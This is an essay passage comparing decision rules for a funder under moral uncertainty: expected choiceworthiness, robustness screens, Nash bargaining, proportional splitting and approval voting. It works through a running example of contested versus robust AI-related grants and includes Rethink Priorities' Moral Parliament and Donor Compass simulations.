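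One of MacAskill's examples is close to the existing-people view. In that example, one population can be better than another only if both contain exactly the same people. Almost all large AI interventions affect who will be born, so on this view they would be incomparable with doing nothing.

Even if this problem makes MEC unusable, that doesn't justify the screen as the only rule left, because the screen has the same problem. An option passes only if it is at least as good as the baseline on every view that counts. If R and doing nothing are incomparable on one of those views, R isn't at least as good on that view, so it fails along with C, and the funder can support almost nothing.

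The obvious repair is to let an option pass unless some view ranks it below the baseline. MacAskill shows that treating incomparability as if it were neutral in this way can make choices go in a circle. In one example, a world government is considering three policies:

| Policy | Population and welfare | Environmental damage |
|---|---|---|
| Mining | 1 billion people at level 4 and 1 billion at level 2 | Moderate |
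| Conservation | 2 billion people at level 2 | None |
| Population growth | 5 billion people at level 2 and 5 billion at level 1 | None |

The government has some credence in three theories, each of which ranks only one pair of policies:

- On a person-affecting theory, only populations of the same size are comparable, and higher average welfare is better. Mining is therefore better than conservation.
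- On an environmentalist theory, average welfare and the environment both matter but can't be weighed against each other. Conservation is better than population growth, because average welfare is higher and the environment is the same.
- On an egalitarian theory, total welfare and equality both matter but can't be weighed against each other. Population growth is better than mining.

If incomparability doesn't count as an objection, mining beats conservation, conservation beats population growth, and population growth beats mining. A government that used the repaired screen and updated its baseline after each change could cycle through the three policies forever.

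MacAskill concludes that dominance should apply only when the remaining theories rank the two options as exactly equal. That prevents the circle, but if even one theory treats R and doing nothing as incomparable, R no longer dominates doing nothing.

MacAskill's own solution changes the order of the steps. Suppose Terry has 99% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in nihilism, and can save a billion happy people or let them die. One approach is to fill the gaps in nihilism with every possible ranking and check whether saving them is always best. It isn't, because one way to fill the gaps makes letting them die better by as much as a trillion lives.

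Terry should instead work out what it is rational to do on each theory before combining them. Nihilism permits both options, so it counts for neither side. Utilitarianism then settles the choice, and Terry should save the billion people.

Suppose the funder in the running example moves 5% of their credence to a theory on which C and R are incomparable, taking it proportionally from the other two views. The favoured view now has 85.5% and the objecting view 9.5%. Under MacAskill's approach, the new theory permits either option, and the break-even exchange rate is still 57 because the favoured view is still nine times as likely as the objecting view.

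The approach can lead people to choose in a circle across separate decisions, though not within a single one. MacAskill thinks this is acceptable because anyone who permits either choice between incomparable options already has to accept such patterns.

Tarsney agrees that the problem is serious but doesn't think it is specific to moral uncertainty. Persuading a friend to join a religion might lead to infinite happiness if the religion is true, or infinite suffering if it is false. For someone who gives both possibilities any credence, the expected value of persuading the friend is undefined, even if that person is certain which moral theory is correct. Tarsney expects a better general theory of decisions to prevent tiny credences from having this effect. But a large credence in incomparability would be harder to set aside, and a funder with 40% credence in the same-people view would still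 need a rule like MacAskill's.

### How economists responded to the same doubt

Economists came to have the same kind of doubt in the 1930s, when Lionel Robbins persuaded many of them that comparing one person's happiness with another's had no scientific basis. He wrote that "every mind is inscrutable to every other mind". According to Sen, economists then turned to the "new welfare economics", which relied on a single test, the Pareto criterion. Under this test, a change is definitely an improvement if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Econlib's *The Poverty of Social Choice* explains that Robbins' criticism did not affect this test because unanimous agreement requires no comparison between people.

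As a result, economists could say very little about conflicts of interest. A tax on the rich that feeds the poor makes some people worse off, so it isn't an improvement by this test. The Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech* for Sen noted that refusing to compare people's welfare had made it impossible to draw interesting conclusions about inequality. By 1965, the economist William Baumol had remarked that statements about the importance of welfare economics were starting to resemble obituaries.

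The Pareto criterion recommends neither the tax nor leaving incomes as they are, so the two are unranked, just as C and R are. Someone who allowed only changes that harm nobody would be adding a rule in favour of the status quo. That rule would forbid even putting out a fire in a city if one person enjoyed watching it, because that person would be worse off.

Economists later found that they could do much more with limited comparisons. Sen explains that knowing who is better off than whom, even without knowing by how much, is enough to escape Arrow's theorem about combining individual rankings. Measuring how strongly each person prefers one option to another isn't enough if well-being can't be compared between people. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, also argue that using more information of this kind is the most promising way to escape the theorem.

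The parallel is imperfect. People can learn about each other's happiness from what they say and do, and Sen cites the philosopher Donald Davidson's argument that it is hard to understand other minds at all without comparing them with our own. A funder has no such evidence about how the stakes on one moral theory compare with those on another, so the funder's range of exchange rates may be much wider.

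But giving every theory a veto is also harder to defend than giving every person one. When a policy benefits some people at the expense of others, those who lose are really worse off, and they may have a legitimate complaint even if the policy does more good than harm. If the favoured view is correct, C is worth 100, with nothing subtracted for the 10 units of harm it does on the objecting view.

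## Other reasons for requiring agreement

A funder who accepts rough comparisons between moral theories may still prefer R, the robust intervention worth 5 on both views, to C, the contested intervention worth 100 on the favoured view and −10 on the objecting view. The figure of 100 could be far too high, or the funder may not trust anyone, including themselves, to reason well about such large stakes. They may also feel they owe an explanation to the people C could harm, or expect to know more about morality later.

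### The highest estimate is probably too high

Suppose a funder estimates the value of many grants and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, the funder has probably overestimated the grant it picks. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who choose this way get less value than they estimated, on average, even if their estimates are unbiased. In one of the paper's illustrations, quoted in *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero, and the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is 0.85 on average.

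The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) stresses that the curse makes estimates over-optimistic but doesn't necessarily lead to bad decisions. If all the estimates are equally reliable, the grant with the highest one is still the best bet. The choice can go wrong when some estimates are much less reliable than others. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* worries that this happens when donors compare AI safety research, whose value is very uncertain, with the short-term benefits of giving cash to poor people.

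*The best cause will disappoint you*, a blog post by titotal, simulates such a comparison. A charity evaluator chooses between 15 well-evidenced interventions and 15 speculative ones. The true effects of both kinds average zero, with a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars. The errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 50 lives for the well-evidenced interventions and 200 for the speculative ones. Over 10,000 runs, an evaluator who took the highest estimate chose a speculative intervention 93% of the time, and this was usually a mistake. An evaluator who ignored the speculative interventions saved nearly twice as many lives.

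That result might seem to support a robustness screen, since many contested AI interventions are speculative. But a third strategy did better still. The evaluator starts from a prior guess that each intervention has no effect, then multiplies each estimate by

1 / (1 + (spread of errors / spread of true effects)²)

This factor is 0.8 for the well-evidenced interventions and 0.2 for the speculative ones. Choosing the highest estimate after this correction saved more lives than ignoring speculative interventions, because a few of them were good enough to choose even after a heavy discount.

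In the running example, with an exchange rate of *k* = 1, R is better only if C's true value on the favoured view is below about 6.7, so the estimate of 100 would have to be at least 15 times too high. The formula gives a correction that large if the errors are about 3.7 times as spread out as the true effects, which is possible for AI grants. titotal reports that GiveWell multiplies the estimated benefit of deworming by 0.13, a nearly eightfold cut, even though that estimate comes from an experiment. The margin is also smaller at higher exchange rates. At *k* = 10, R is better if C's benefit is overstated by a factor of about five.

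But R's value may be overstated too. Safeguards against vast suffering, for example, can be robust and still very speculative, because nobody has ever observed what they are meant to prevent. If the funder has overstated all the values of C and R by the same factor, however large, C stays ahead at *k* = 1. Shrinking an estimate towards zero also never turns a benefit into a harm, so it doesn't change which interventions pass the screen.

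The risk of overestimation is therefore a reason to discount unreliable estimates, whether the intervention is contested or robust. It is hard to know how large the discount should be, because nobody can directly observe the spread of true effects or of errors.

### Bad reasoning about high stakes

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argued in 2026 that people shouldn't always act on abstract moral arguments they can't refute. The flaw in a plausible argument is often hard to find, so anyone who followed every argument they couldn't answer would be at the mercy of people better at arguing.

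Chappell's main example is a prominent longtermist (someone who gives great weight to the long-term future) who said he would accept a 49% chance of destroying the world for a 51% chance of doubling its value. Each gamble raises expected value by 2%. After ten in a row, expected value would be about 22% higher, but the world would have only about a 0.1% chance of surviving. The longtermist later went to prison after gambling with his customers' deposits.

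Relying on common sense is dangerous too, since slavery was once commonly accepted. Chappell therefore proposes guardrails that limit the harm from bad reasoning while preserving the benefits of careful reasoning. People may use speculative arguments to add to the causes they support, such as shrimp welfare or the long-term future, because this protects against more kinds of moral disaster. They shouldn't use them to justify gambling with the world, or stealing or killing for the greater good. Calculations in favour of such acts are usually wrong, and people can't tell from their own reasoning whether theirs is the exception. Chappell suggests checking whether the case is a commonsense exception, such as lying to a murderer about where the victim is hiding.

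A funder who applies a robustness screen rejects C, which avoids a possible harm of 10 but gives up a possible benefit of 100. Chappell warns that ignoring unusual causes can be disastrous in expectation. If a credible worldview implies that the stakes are immense, people need overwhelming confidence that it is wrong before they can safely dismiss it. The funder in the running example has 90% credence in the favoured view, which falls far short of that.

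The screen could also allow some of the acts that Chappell's guardrails forbid. Under the total view, the suffering-focused view and the existing-people view, an act's value depends on its effects on welfare, so stealing money to pay for safeguards would pass if its effects seemed good under all three.

Adding a view based on duties might not help. Chappell points out that most such views also allow people to break a moral rule when the stakes are high enough, and the dangerous cases are the ones with high stakes. Chappell relies instead on the factual claim that violence and theft for good causes usually backfire. A funder who accepts this claim can include it in their estimates under MEC and can also refuse to consider such acts at all.

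Bad reasoning can also affect the screen, because somebody has to decide which views are credible and whether a grant is slightly good or slightly harmful under each. A funder who dislikes an unusual grant could probably find a view under which it is harmful.

This concern supports strictly banning a narrow class of acts and discounting estimates that depend on long chains of speculative reasoning, but it doesn't support rejecting every intervention that is harmful according to at least one credible view.

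### Justifying a risk to the people exposed to it

People who may suffer because of a decision can reasonably ask for the reasons behind it. Van de Poel (2025), in *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty*, argues that MEC makes it impossible to answer them properly. The decision doesn't have to be right, but whoever makes it should be able to state the moral reasons for it and explain why those reasons favour it on balance. Van de Poel calls this requirement weak justifiability.

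In the paper's example, a government is deciding whether to impose a lockdown during the Covid-19 pandemic. It is unsure whether to seek the greatest benefit overall, protect the most vulnerable people, or minimize restrictions on freedom. The numbers are invented, and the government's credence in each view is in brackets.

| Option | Utilitarianism (30%) | Social justice (50%) | Libertarianism (20%) | Expected choiceworthiness |
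|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lockdown | 30 | 10 | 60 | 26 |
| Partial lockdown | 50 | 20 | 5 | 26 |
| Full lockdown | 20 | 50 | 0 | 31 |

Under MEC, the government chooses a full lockdown. If people ask why, it can show them the calculation, but van de Poel finds this technocratic and unconvincing. Van de Poel accepts weighing reasons for and against a decision, but objects that MEC combines the weight of each reason with the probability that a theory is correct, so nobody can tell how much each reason counted.

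Van de Poel considers two replies. The first is that a fair procedure can justify a decision, as an election does. But an election has a democratic legitimacy that one decision-maker's credences lack. The second is that MEC makes the right decision more likely. Van de Poel answers that this is disputed, and that even if it were true, the better chance of being right might not be worth the loss of justifiability.

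A stronger reply is that people can give uncertainty as part of their reasons. The government could explain that a full lockdown protects those most likely to die, that it thinks their claims probably matter most, and that it takes the loss of freedom seriously but thinks freedom is less likely to be what should decide the matter. A doctor can justify a treatment similarly, by explaining that it will probably work but has a small chance of causing an allergic reaction. Anyone who accepts the doctor's explanation but rejects the government's has to say why moral uncertainty is different from uncertainty about a treatment's effects.

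Even if MEC fails this test, two rules that pass it, My Favourite Theory and choosing the option most likely to be right, would still lead the funder to choose C. According to van de Poel, people can justify a decision made under either rule by citing the reasons given by the theories that support the decision. Maximin, which favours R, also allows a justification, but van de Poel criticizes it for ignoring credences. In the lockdown case, maximin rules out a lockdown because of libertarianism, the view the government finds least likely.

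A robustness screen has the same fault. If no lockdown is the baseline, a partial lockdown is better under two views with a combined credence of 80%, but it fails the screen because it is worse under libertarianism. A full lockdown fails too. The government would have to tell elderly people with serious illnesses that it left them unprotected because of a view it considers 80% likely to be wrong.

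Van de Poel proposes treating moral uncertainty as one consideration among others throughout the discussion, instead of applying a formula at the end. One way to do this is to imagine how a decision might turn out, judge each outcome from several moral viewpoints, and try to avoid outcomes that are unacceptable on any credible viewpoint. This resembles a screen, but an outcome can be slightly worse than the baseline without being unacceptable. If every outcome is unacceptable on some view, the decision-maker may look for the least unacceptable outcome.

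The demand for justification is strongest when an intervention itself puts people in serious danger without their consent, as launching a risky superintelligence would. It supports discounting such interventions heavily and a duty to explain decisions publicly. It is a weaker reason to reject grants that reduce a danger people already face, because those people could also ask the funder to justify leaving them exposed to it.

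### Waiting for moral knowledge

MacAskill and colleagues point out that every past generation has committed terrible wrongs partly because of false moral views. Common beliefs about who deserved moral concern helped to sustain slavery and the subjection of women, though both also served powerful people's interests. It would be very surprising if ours were the first generation to get morality even broadly right. If people may understand morality better in future, an irreversible step has an extra disadvantage, because they won't be able to correct it.

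To see how large this loss is in the running example, suppose C can't be reversed, but the funder could wait and learn for certain which view is correct. They would then choose C if the favoured view was correct and R if the objecting view was. The last column shows how much of C's benefit on the favoured view a delay could destroy before waiting became worse than acting now.

| Exchange rate *k* | Expected value of C now | Expected value of waiting | Gain from waiting | Largest acceptable loss of C's benefit |
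|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89 | 90.5 | 1.5 | 1.7% |
| 10 | 80 | 95 | 15 | 17% |
| 50 | 40 | 115 | 75 | 83% |

The extra loss from acting now is tiny at *k* = 1. It becomes large as *k* approaches the break-even rate of 57, because the choice between C and R is then close and a mistake on the objecting view is serious.

Real moral research won't produce certainty, so waiting is worth less than the table suggests. Suppose research points to the correct view 90% of the time. If it supported the objecting view, the funder's credence in the favoured view would fall from 90% to 50%. At *k* = 1, C would still be the better choice, so the funder would have gained nothing by waiting. The research would have to be right more than 98% of the time to affect the decision, though about 85% would be enough at *k* = 10.

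Moral knowledge can still be worth a great deal, as it was for the foundation choosing between malaria prevention and better conditions for hens. MacAskill and colleagues also describe a student who could become a lawyer and support her family, or work for a charity and save a hundred strangers' lives. She is 95% confident that helping her family is a hundred times as important, and 5% confident that strangers count equally. If studying ethics would settle the question, she should be willing to spend just over 16 years of a 40-year career on it. MacAskill and colleagues don't expect her to need that long, since a few years might teach her most of what she could learn.

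Waiting can also do irreversible harm. If C prevents extinction and the danger arrives while the funder is still studying ethics, the delay destroys all of C's value and any chance of learning more about morality. People who might have lived much longer with superintelligence will die during a long pause. A dictator could use AI to make one set of values permanent before anyone has agreed on better ones.

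People can also act on what they have learned without waiting for agreement. A campaigner in 1800 who supported only changes that every widely respected moral view approved could hardly have opposed slavery.

Because moral progress is possible, a funder has reason to discount irreversible steps, and to discount them more when people are likely to learn something soon that could change the decision. Near the break-even exchange rate, the discount may be large enough to justify postponing C. The funder should apply the same reasoning to robust interventions, because a measure that is acceptable on every current moral view could look wrong to people who know more.

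The best response is often to make an intervention easier to reverse. Van de Poel notes that moral uncertainty can be a reason to choose policies that people can adjust later. For example, a temporary limit on creating AI systems that might suffer leaves more room for correction than a permanent ban or no limit.

### Tiny credences and enormous stakes

Under MEC, a very unlikely theory with enormous stakes can outweigh all the others. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, gives the example of someone with 99.999% credence in a moderate theory and 0.001% in an extreme one. One option is worth 10 on the moderate theory and 5 on the extreme one, while the other is worth 5 and 1,000,000. The second option has the higher expected choiceworthiness, about 15 compared with 10. MacAskill and colleagues expect the best solution to this problem for uncertainty about facts to work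 for moral uncertainty too. Baker doubts this, because one common solution caps value, and a morally uncertain person should give some credence to theories without a cap. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* proves that theories with arbitrarily small credences can dominate decisions under both MEC and maximin. It also proves that choosing the option with the highest credence-weighted median value prevents this, but that rule ignores every other theory once one has more than half of a person's credence. A robustness screen can give an unlikely theory even more power, because the objecting view would block C however little was at stake on it. The problem is a reason to discount interventions whose expected value comes mostly from a tiny credence in an extreme theory, but not to reject an intervention just because it is contested.

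## Less strict rules and what they cost

A funder who finds a robustness screen too strict can use one of several rules that fall between it and maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC). These rules are easiest to compare on a single budget.

Suppose a funder has three units of money to divide between two interventions. The contested one, C, is worth 100 per unit on the favoured view and −10 on the objecting view. The robust one, R, is worth 5 per unit on both. The funder still has 90% credence in the favoured view and 10% in the objecting view. Returns are constant, and the funder can divide the budget in any proportion.

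| Rule | Units for C | Units for R | Value on the favoured view | Value on the objecting view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen each grant separately | 0 | 3 | 15 | 15 |
| Screen the whole package | 1 | 2 | 110 | 0 |
| Nash bargaining, with doing nothing as the fallback | 0.88 | 2.12 | 99 | 1.7 |
| Split the budget 90/10 by credence | 2.7 | 0.3 | 271.5 | −25.5 |
| MEC at *k* = 1 | 3 | 0 | 300 | −30 |

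Moving one unit from R to C gains 95 on the favoured view and loses 15 on the objecting view, so the rules differ only in how much money the funder moves. A screen for each grant lets the funder move none. A package screen lets them move money until the total on the objecting view falls to zero, which happens after one unit. Several packages pass, and the table shows the one that is best on the favoured view. Under MEC, each unit moved adds 84 to expected choiceworthiness, so the funder moves all three.

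A funder who screens each grant loses 285 on the favoured view compared with following MEC. Screening the grants as a package reduces the loss to 190, and a 90/10 split reduces it to 28.5.

### Nash bargaining

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a way to predict the deal that two people would reach if both could gain by cooperating. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) applies it to moral views. The funder imagines that each view has a delegate who wants whatever is best on that view, then works out what the delegates would agree to.

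The answer depends on the fallback, which is what happens if the delegates fail to agree. For each plan, the funder calculates the gain over the fallback on each view, raises that gain to the power of their credence in the view, and multiplies the results. The delegates agree on the plan with the highest product. If *x* units go to C and the fallback is doing nothing, the product is

(15 + 95*x*)⁰·⁹ × (15 − 15*x*)⁰·¹

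The product is highest where its logarithm is highest, which is where

0.9 × 95 / (15 + 95*x*) = 0.1 × 15 / (15 − 15*x*)

This gives *x* = 84/95, or about 0.88. The plan is worth 15 + 84 = 99 on the favoured view and about 15 − 13.3 = 1.7 on the objecting view.

The funder can do this without an exchange rate between the different views' units of value. If all the objecting view's numbers are multiplied by 1,000, every plan's product is multiplied by 1,000⁰·¹, or about 2, so the same plan still ranks first.

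A funder can also use bargaining to choose among several packages that pass a screen. In the earlier example with two contested grants, A and B were worth 9 on each of two views, A and R were worth 12 and 1, B and R were worth 1 and 12, and R twice was worth 4 on each. At equal credences, the funder can compare the products of the two values, which are 81, 12, 12 and 16, and choose A and B. With more than about 88% credence in the first view, the funder would choose A and R instead.

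When doing nothing is the fallback, bargaining is slightly more restrictive than a package screen. For the three-unit budget, the plan's value on the favoured view is 110 times the funder's credence in that view, as long as the credence is above about 14%. At 99% credence, the value is 108.9. It can't exceed 110 while the funder gives the objecting view any credence, because that view's delegate can refuse any plan that is worse than doing nothing on that view. A funder with one-in-a-million credence in the objecting view would still give up 190 of the 300 available.

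### Choosing the fallback

When a union and an employer negotiate, the facts usually determine what will happen if the talks fail. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that moral views don't literally negotiate, so the funder has to choose a fallback, and that choice can change the result completely.

| Fallback | Units for C | Value on the favoured view | Value on the objecting view |
|---|---|---|---|
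| Doing nothing | 0.88 | 99 | 1.7 |
| A lottery with a 90% chance of three units for C and a 10% chance of three for R | 2.7 | 271.5 | −25.5 |
| The lowest value on each view among undominated plans | 2.7 | 271.5 | −25.5 |
| An existing programme that spends everything on R | 0 | 15 | 15 |

The lottery has an expected value of 271.5 on the favoured view and −25.5 on the objecting view. No plan is better for both delegates, so they settle for one with the same values. In the third row, the fallback is worth 15 on the favoured view, the value of spending everything on R, and −30 on the objecting view, the value of spending everything on C. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that this fallback always gives the same result as the lottery when the funder can only mix two options that the views rank in opposite orders.

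In the last row, the delegates can't find a change to the existing programme that is better on both views, so the funder keeps it. The funder would also keep a programme that spent everything on C. Bargaining can therefore protect the status quo in the same way as a screen.

The fallback can also depend on options nobody would choose. Suppose the funder sets it, on each view, at the value of the worst plan they could afford, and one option is to sabotage other people's safety work. Sabotage is worth −1,000 per unit on the favoured view and 0 on the objecting view. The fallback is then −3,000 on the favoured view and −30 on the objecting view, and the delegates agree to spend everything on R. On the favoured view, spending the budget on C improves on the fallback by less than a tenth more than spending it on R does, so that view's delegate has little to bargain for.

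Marcus Davis, who heads Rethink Priorities, describes a related problem in *We should be more uncertain about cause prioritization based on philosophical arguments*. A delegate could behave like a coalition partner who bargains hard, or like a terrorist who refuses any deal short of total victory. Davis thinks the right comparison depends partly on what the funder wants from the method.

In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining to be worse than at least one version of MEC. In the published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, they leave open which is better.

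### Splitting the budget by credence

Proportional splitting is a simpler rule, under which a funder with 90% credence in a view spends 90% of the budget on whatever is best on that view. Kaczmarek and colleagues note that some large donors already do something similar, including Coefficient Giving, which sets aside money for each of several worldviews.

Their main example is Jane, who is giving away her fortune. One moral theory favours deworming pills for children abroad, and another favours soup kitchens in her home town. If she has 60% credence in the first theory and 40% in the second, she divides the money 60/40. Suppose that, on a shared scale, each theory values a dollar given to its preferred charity at 5 and a dollar given to the other at 1. If Jane has $100 to give, the split has an expected choiceworthiness of 308, about 9% less than the 340 from giving everything to deworming.

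In the three-unit example, the split loses more than that on the objecting view. The 0.3 units spent on R do 1.5 units of good, and the 2.7 units spent on C do 27 units of harm. The split would avoid net harm on that view only if the funder spent at least two-thirds of the budget on R. Splitting guarantees each view a share of the money but doesn't limit how much harm the rest does according to that view. It therefore works better for charities such as Jane's, which neither help nor hinder each other, than for contested interventions.

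Splitting can even be worse than another plan on every theory. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine a flood in a quarry, with ten giraffes in one mineshaft and twenty canaries in another. A rescuer has enough bricks to fully block one shaft, which saves the animals in it and drowns the others. Partly blocking both shafts kills all the animals. If the rescuer does nothing, six giraffes and twelve canaries survive. The rescuer gives equal credence to a theory on which all the animals count equally and one on which a canary counts for a quarter as much as a giraffe. The theories favour blocking different shafts, so a rescuer who follows the proportional rule divides the bricks between the shafts and gets the worst result on both theories.

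Kaczmarek and colleagues avoid this by combining splitting with bargaining. Each delegate owns a share of the money and spends it as they like, unless the delegates can find a deal that is better for everyone. In the earlier case of the donor torn between fertility and contraception charities, the delegates agree to buy bed nets instead of cancelling each other out. In the three-unit example, moving any money from C to R is a loss on the favoured view, so there is no such deal and the budget stays at 90/10.

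When the options can't be divided, as in the quarry, each delegate instead owns a chance of making the decision. Without a deal, a coin toss decides which shaft the rescuer blocks, which is worth 15 on average on the first theory and 7.5 on the second. Doing nothing is worth 18 and 9, so the delegates agree on that. (Kaczmarek and colleagues give 16 and 8, but the survivors add up to 18 and 9.)

If the delegates can't agree, the choice could come down to a lottery. Someone with 10% credence that they should push a man in front of a trolley to save two people would then have a 10% chance of pushing him. One of the paper's three authors finds this plausible, while another finds it "wildly unattractive". The three also consider a version in which people choose the option most likely to win the lottery. A funder with one indivisible grant would then choose C, as they would under My Favourite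 Theory.

### How the losses depend on the exchange rate

Only MEC requires an exchange rate, but how much the funder loses by following the other rules depends on the correct rate. The table shows how far each plan falls short of the best one in expected choiceworthiness.

| Plan | Loss at *k* = 1 | Loss at *k* = 10 | Loss at *k* = 57 | Loss at *k* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen each grant | 252 | 212 | 0 | 0 |
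| Screen the package | 168 | 141 | 0 | 65 |
| Nash bargaining from doing nothing | 178 | 149 | 0 | 57 |
| Split 90/10 | 25 | 21 | 0 | 174 |
| Spend everything on C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 194 |

At the break-even rate of 57, C and R are equally good, so every plan has the same value. When the rate is lower, the funder loses value by spending less on C, and when it is higher, they gain value by doing so.

If *k* could be anything from 1 to 100, the largest possible loss is about the same for the package screen (168), the split (174) and bargaining (178), although the plans are very different. A funder who mainly wanted to avoid a large loss could do better than all three by spending about 1.7 units on C, which would limit the loss to about 109 at any rate in the range. To do this, the funder would need a range of rates but wouldn't need to know which one is correct.

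### Approval voting

Under approval voting, each delegate approves every plan that is close enough to the best one on their view, and the plan with the most approval, weighted by credence, wins. This rule resembles a robustness screen because it favours plans that many views find acceptable, even if no view considers them the best.

The funder has to decide how close a plan must come to a delegate's best option for that delegate to approve it. Suppose delegates approve any plan whose value on their own view is at least halfway from that of the worst division of the three units to that of the best. Then the only plan both delegates approve is an even split of 1.5 units each, which is worth 157.5 on the favoured view and −7.5 on the objecting view.

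If plans have to get at least 60% of the way, no plan satisfies both delegates. The highest approval is then 90%, from the favoured view's delegate alone. Every plan with at least 1.8 units for C reaches 90%, including spending everything on C. Davis reports that Rethink Priorities had to set such a threshold for its own simulations and that there is no natural way to choose one.

The even split also shows how approval voting differs from a screen. Every delegate approves it, but a screen would exclude it because it is worse than doing nothing on the objecting view. Spending everything on R passes a screen, but the favoured view's delegate rejects it as the worst available division of the money.

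### Simulations with an imaginary parliament

Rethink Priorities has compared several of these rules using more worldviews and projects. Its Moral Parliament Tool, released in 2024, gives each worldview delegates in proportion to the user's credence in it. A worldview consists mainly of weights between 0 and 1 for questions such as which animals matter, whether future people count, and how much preventing harm matters compared with creating benefits. The tool combines these weights with estimates of whom each project helps, how likely it is to succeed, and how much good success would do.

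The researchers used the tool to model the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the best ways to do good. They based the delegates roughly on a 2019 survey of its members. About two-thirds of the delegates were utilitarians, and a quarter of those were negative utilitarians, who value reducing suffering but not creating pleasure. The other third represented views further from standard utilitarianism.

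The delegates chose among nine hypothetical projects. Three concerned global health and poverty: treating tuberculosis, giving cash to poor people, and promoting just treatment of humans. Three would help chickens, shrimp and other animals. The last three would reduce the risk of global catastrophes. One would work on AI, one would work on pandemics, and the third, the Cassandra Fund, would raise public awareness of existential threats in order to get safety laws passed.

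| Rule | Where the money went |
|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | Work against global catastrophes |
| MEC | Shrimp welfare and AI |
| Ranked-choice voting | Shrimp welfare only |
| Approval voting | A mix of projects from different causes, with little for standard global health work |
| Proportional splitting and Nash bargaining | The widest mix of projects |

Shrimp welfare and AI did well under MEC because the stakes for each are very large under some worldviews. Splitting and bargaining gave similar results because bargaining in the tool starts from a proportional split, as in Kaczmarek and colleagues' version. Projects in the simulation had diminishing returns, which favors spreading money across them, but the researchers found the same general pattern without diminishing returns.

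They also tested how each rule responds when a project becomes more valuable, this time giving every worldview the same number of delegates. With the tool's default settings, the Cassandra Fund would do more than 1,000 times as much good as the tuberculosis project if it succeeded and all its effects counted fully. It still did poorly under MEC, bargaining and approval voting. When the researchers increased its value another tenfold, it won under MEC and bargaining, but not under approval voting.

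A larger benefit to future people doesn't win over delegates whose worldviews count only people alive now. Approval voting can therefore lose a great deal of expected value for the same reason a screen can.

Davis used the tool in 2025 to compare the rules more systematically. He gave equal credence to every theory in the tool, then tried leaving out Nietzscheanism, using only consequentialist theories, and giving popular theories more weight. In each case he chose three projects each from global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks. With the same moral views and facts, some rules allocated at least 75% of the money to global health, others to animal welfare and others to catastrophic risks. In some cases a single cause got nearly all the money.

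When Davis added a campaign against the worst methods of pest control to the consequentialist version, the allocation changed substantially under the Borda rule but only slightly under the others. Adding the campaign could increase funding for some existing projects, rather than reducing funding for all of them in proportion.

These simulations show that the choice of rule can matter as much as the choice of moral theory. They don't measure what a funder would lose by using a robustness screen, because none of the rules was a screen and Rethink Priorities designed the projects to bring out differences between worldviews. It also set the projects' default sizes partly so that each worldview would rank them in an intuitive order. Changing those sizes can also be decisive, since an arts charity comes first on almost every worldview except negative utilitarianism if a user makes its benefits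 large enough.

### Scores for real funds

The Donor Compass, which Rethink Priorities launched in May 2026, applies similar methods to real charitable funds. *How the Donor Compass model works* gives scores for two worldviews that count only human welfare and include the far future. The first takes the plain average of all possible outcomes. The second starts to discount very good but unlikely outcomes above the 97.5th percentile and ignores those above the 99.9th.

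| Fund | Score on the risk-neutral worldview | Score on the sceptical worldview |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel Bio (biosecurity) | 1.12 × 10³¹ | −5.18 × 10²⁹ |
| Nuclear fund | 1.11 × 10³¹ | −5.21 × 10²⁹ |
| AI fund | 1.10 × 10³⁰ | −2.71 × 10³¹ |
| GiveWell (global health) | 20,024 | 19,796 |
| Lead Exposure Action Fund | 18,689 | 16,994 |

The first three funds get nearly all their value from a small chance of saving an enormous number of future lives. Without that chance, their average effect in the model is slightly harmful, and because the future is so large, even a slight harm produces a huge negative score.

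Suppose a donor has $10 million and places 80% credence in the sceptical worldview and 20% in the risk-neutral one. Under a proportional split, GiveWell gets $8 million and Sentinel Bio gets $2 million. Under MEC, Sentinel Bio gets all $10 million, because its expected score is about 1.8 × 10³⁰ and GiveWell's is about 20,000.

Applying a robustness screen to the same scores would send all the money to GiveWell. A package screen would hardly change that, because on the sceptical worldview the harm done by giving a single cent to Sentinel Bio would outweigh the good done by giving $10 million to GiveWell. Bargaining with doing nothing as the fallback would fail for the same reason. Less strict rules recover much of the lost value in the three-unit example because the harm per unit of C is only twice the benefit per unit of R. When the harm on the objecting view is far larger than any available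 benefit, only rules that allow a net harm on that view can recover much.

The screen matters less for the AI fund. At these credences its expected score is about −2.1 × 10³¹, so it loses under MEC too. It would need more than about 96% credence in the risk-neutral worldview just to beat doing nothing, and none of the walkthrough's example allocations gives it any money. But the two worldviews disagree about how to treat unlikely outcomes, not about whose welfare counts or how bad suffering is. Comparing the total view with a suffering-focused view could give very different scores.

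### Averaging over the rules

Rethink Priorities' Cross-Cause Fund uses the same model to distribute donations. According to Rethink Priorities' *Methodology*, the model now has six rules, each of which allocates the whole budget. The researchers give each rule a credence, and the fund follows the average of the allocations, weighted by credence. Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* explains that the researchers favour bargaining methods such as Nash's, partly to stop one extreme view from controlling the budget.

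This is a proportional split between rules instead of moral views, and it has a similar weakness. If a funder with three units gave equal credence to the five rules in the first table, they would spend about 1.5 units on C. The plan would be worth about 159 on the favoured view and −7.8 on the objecting view, even though three of the five rules forbid any plan that is worse than nothing on the objecting view.

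The allocation can also be hard to predict from any one input. When the fund launched, its model cut the estimated value of all work outside AI by 40%, to allow for the chance that AI would make that work less useful or irrelevant. A commenter who thought the cut too small questioned giving 46% of the money to animal welfare. Davis replied that raising the cut to 90% would send little more money to AI, because the result also depends on attitudes to risk, diminishing returns and how the model combines worldviews.

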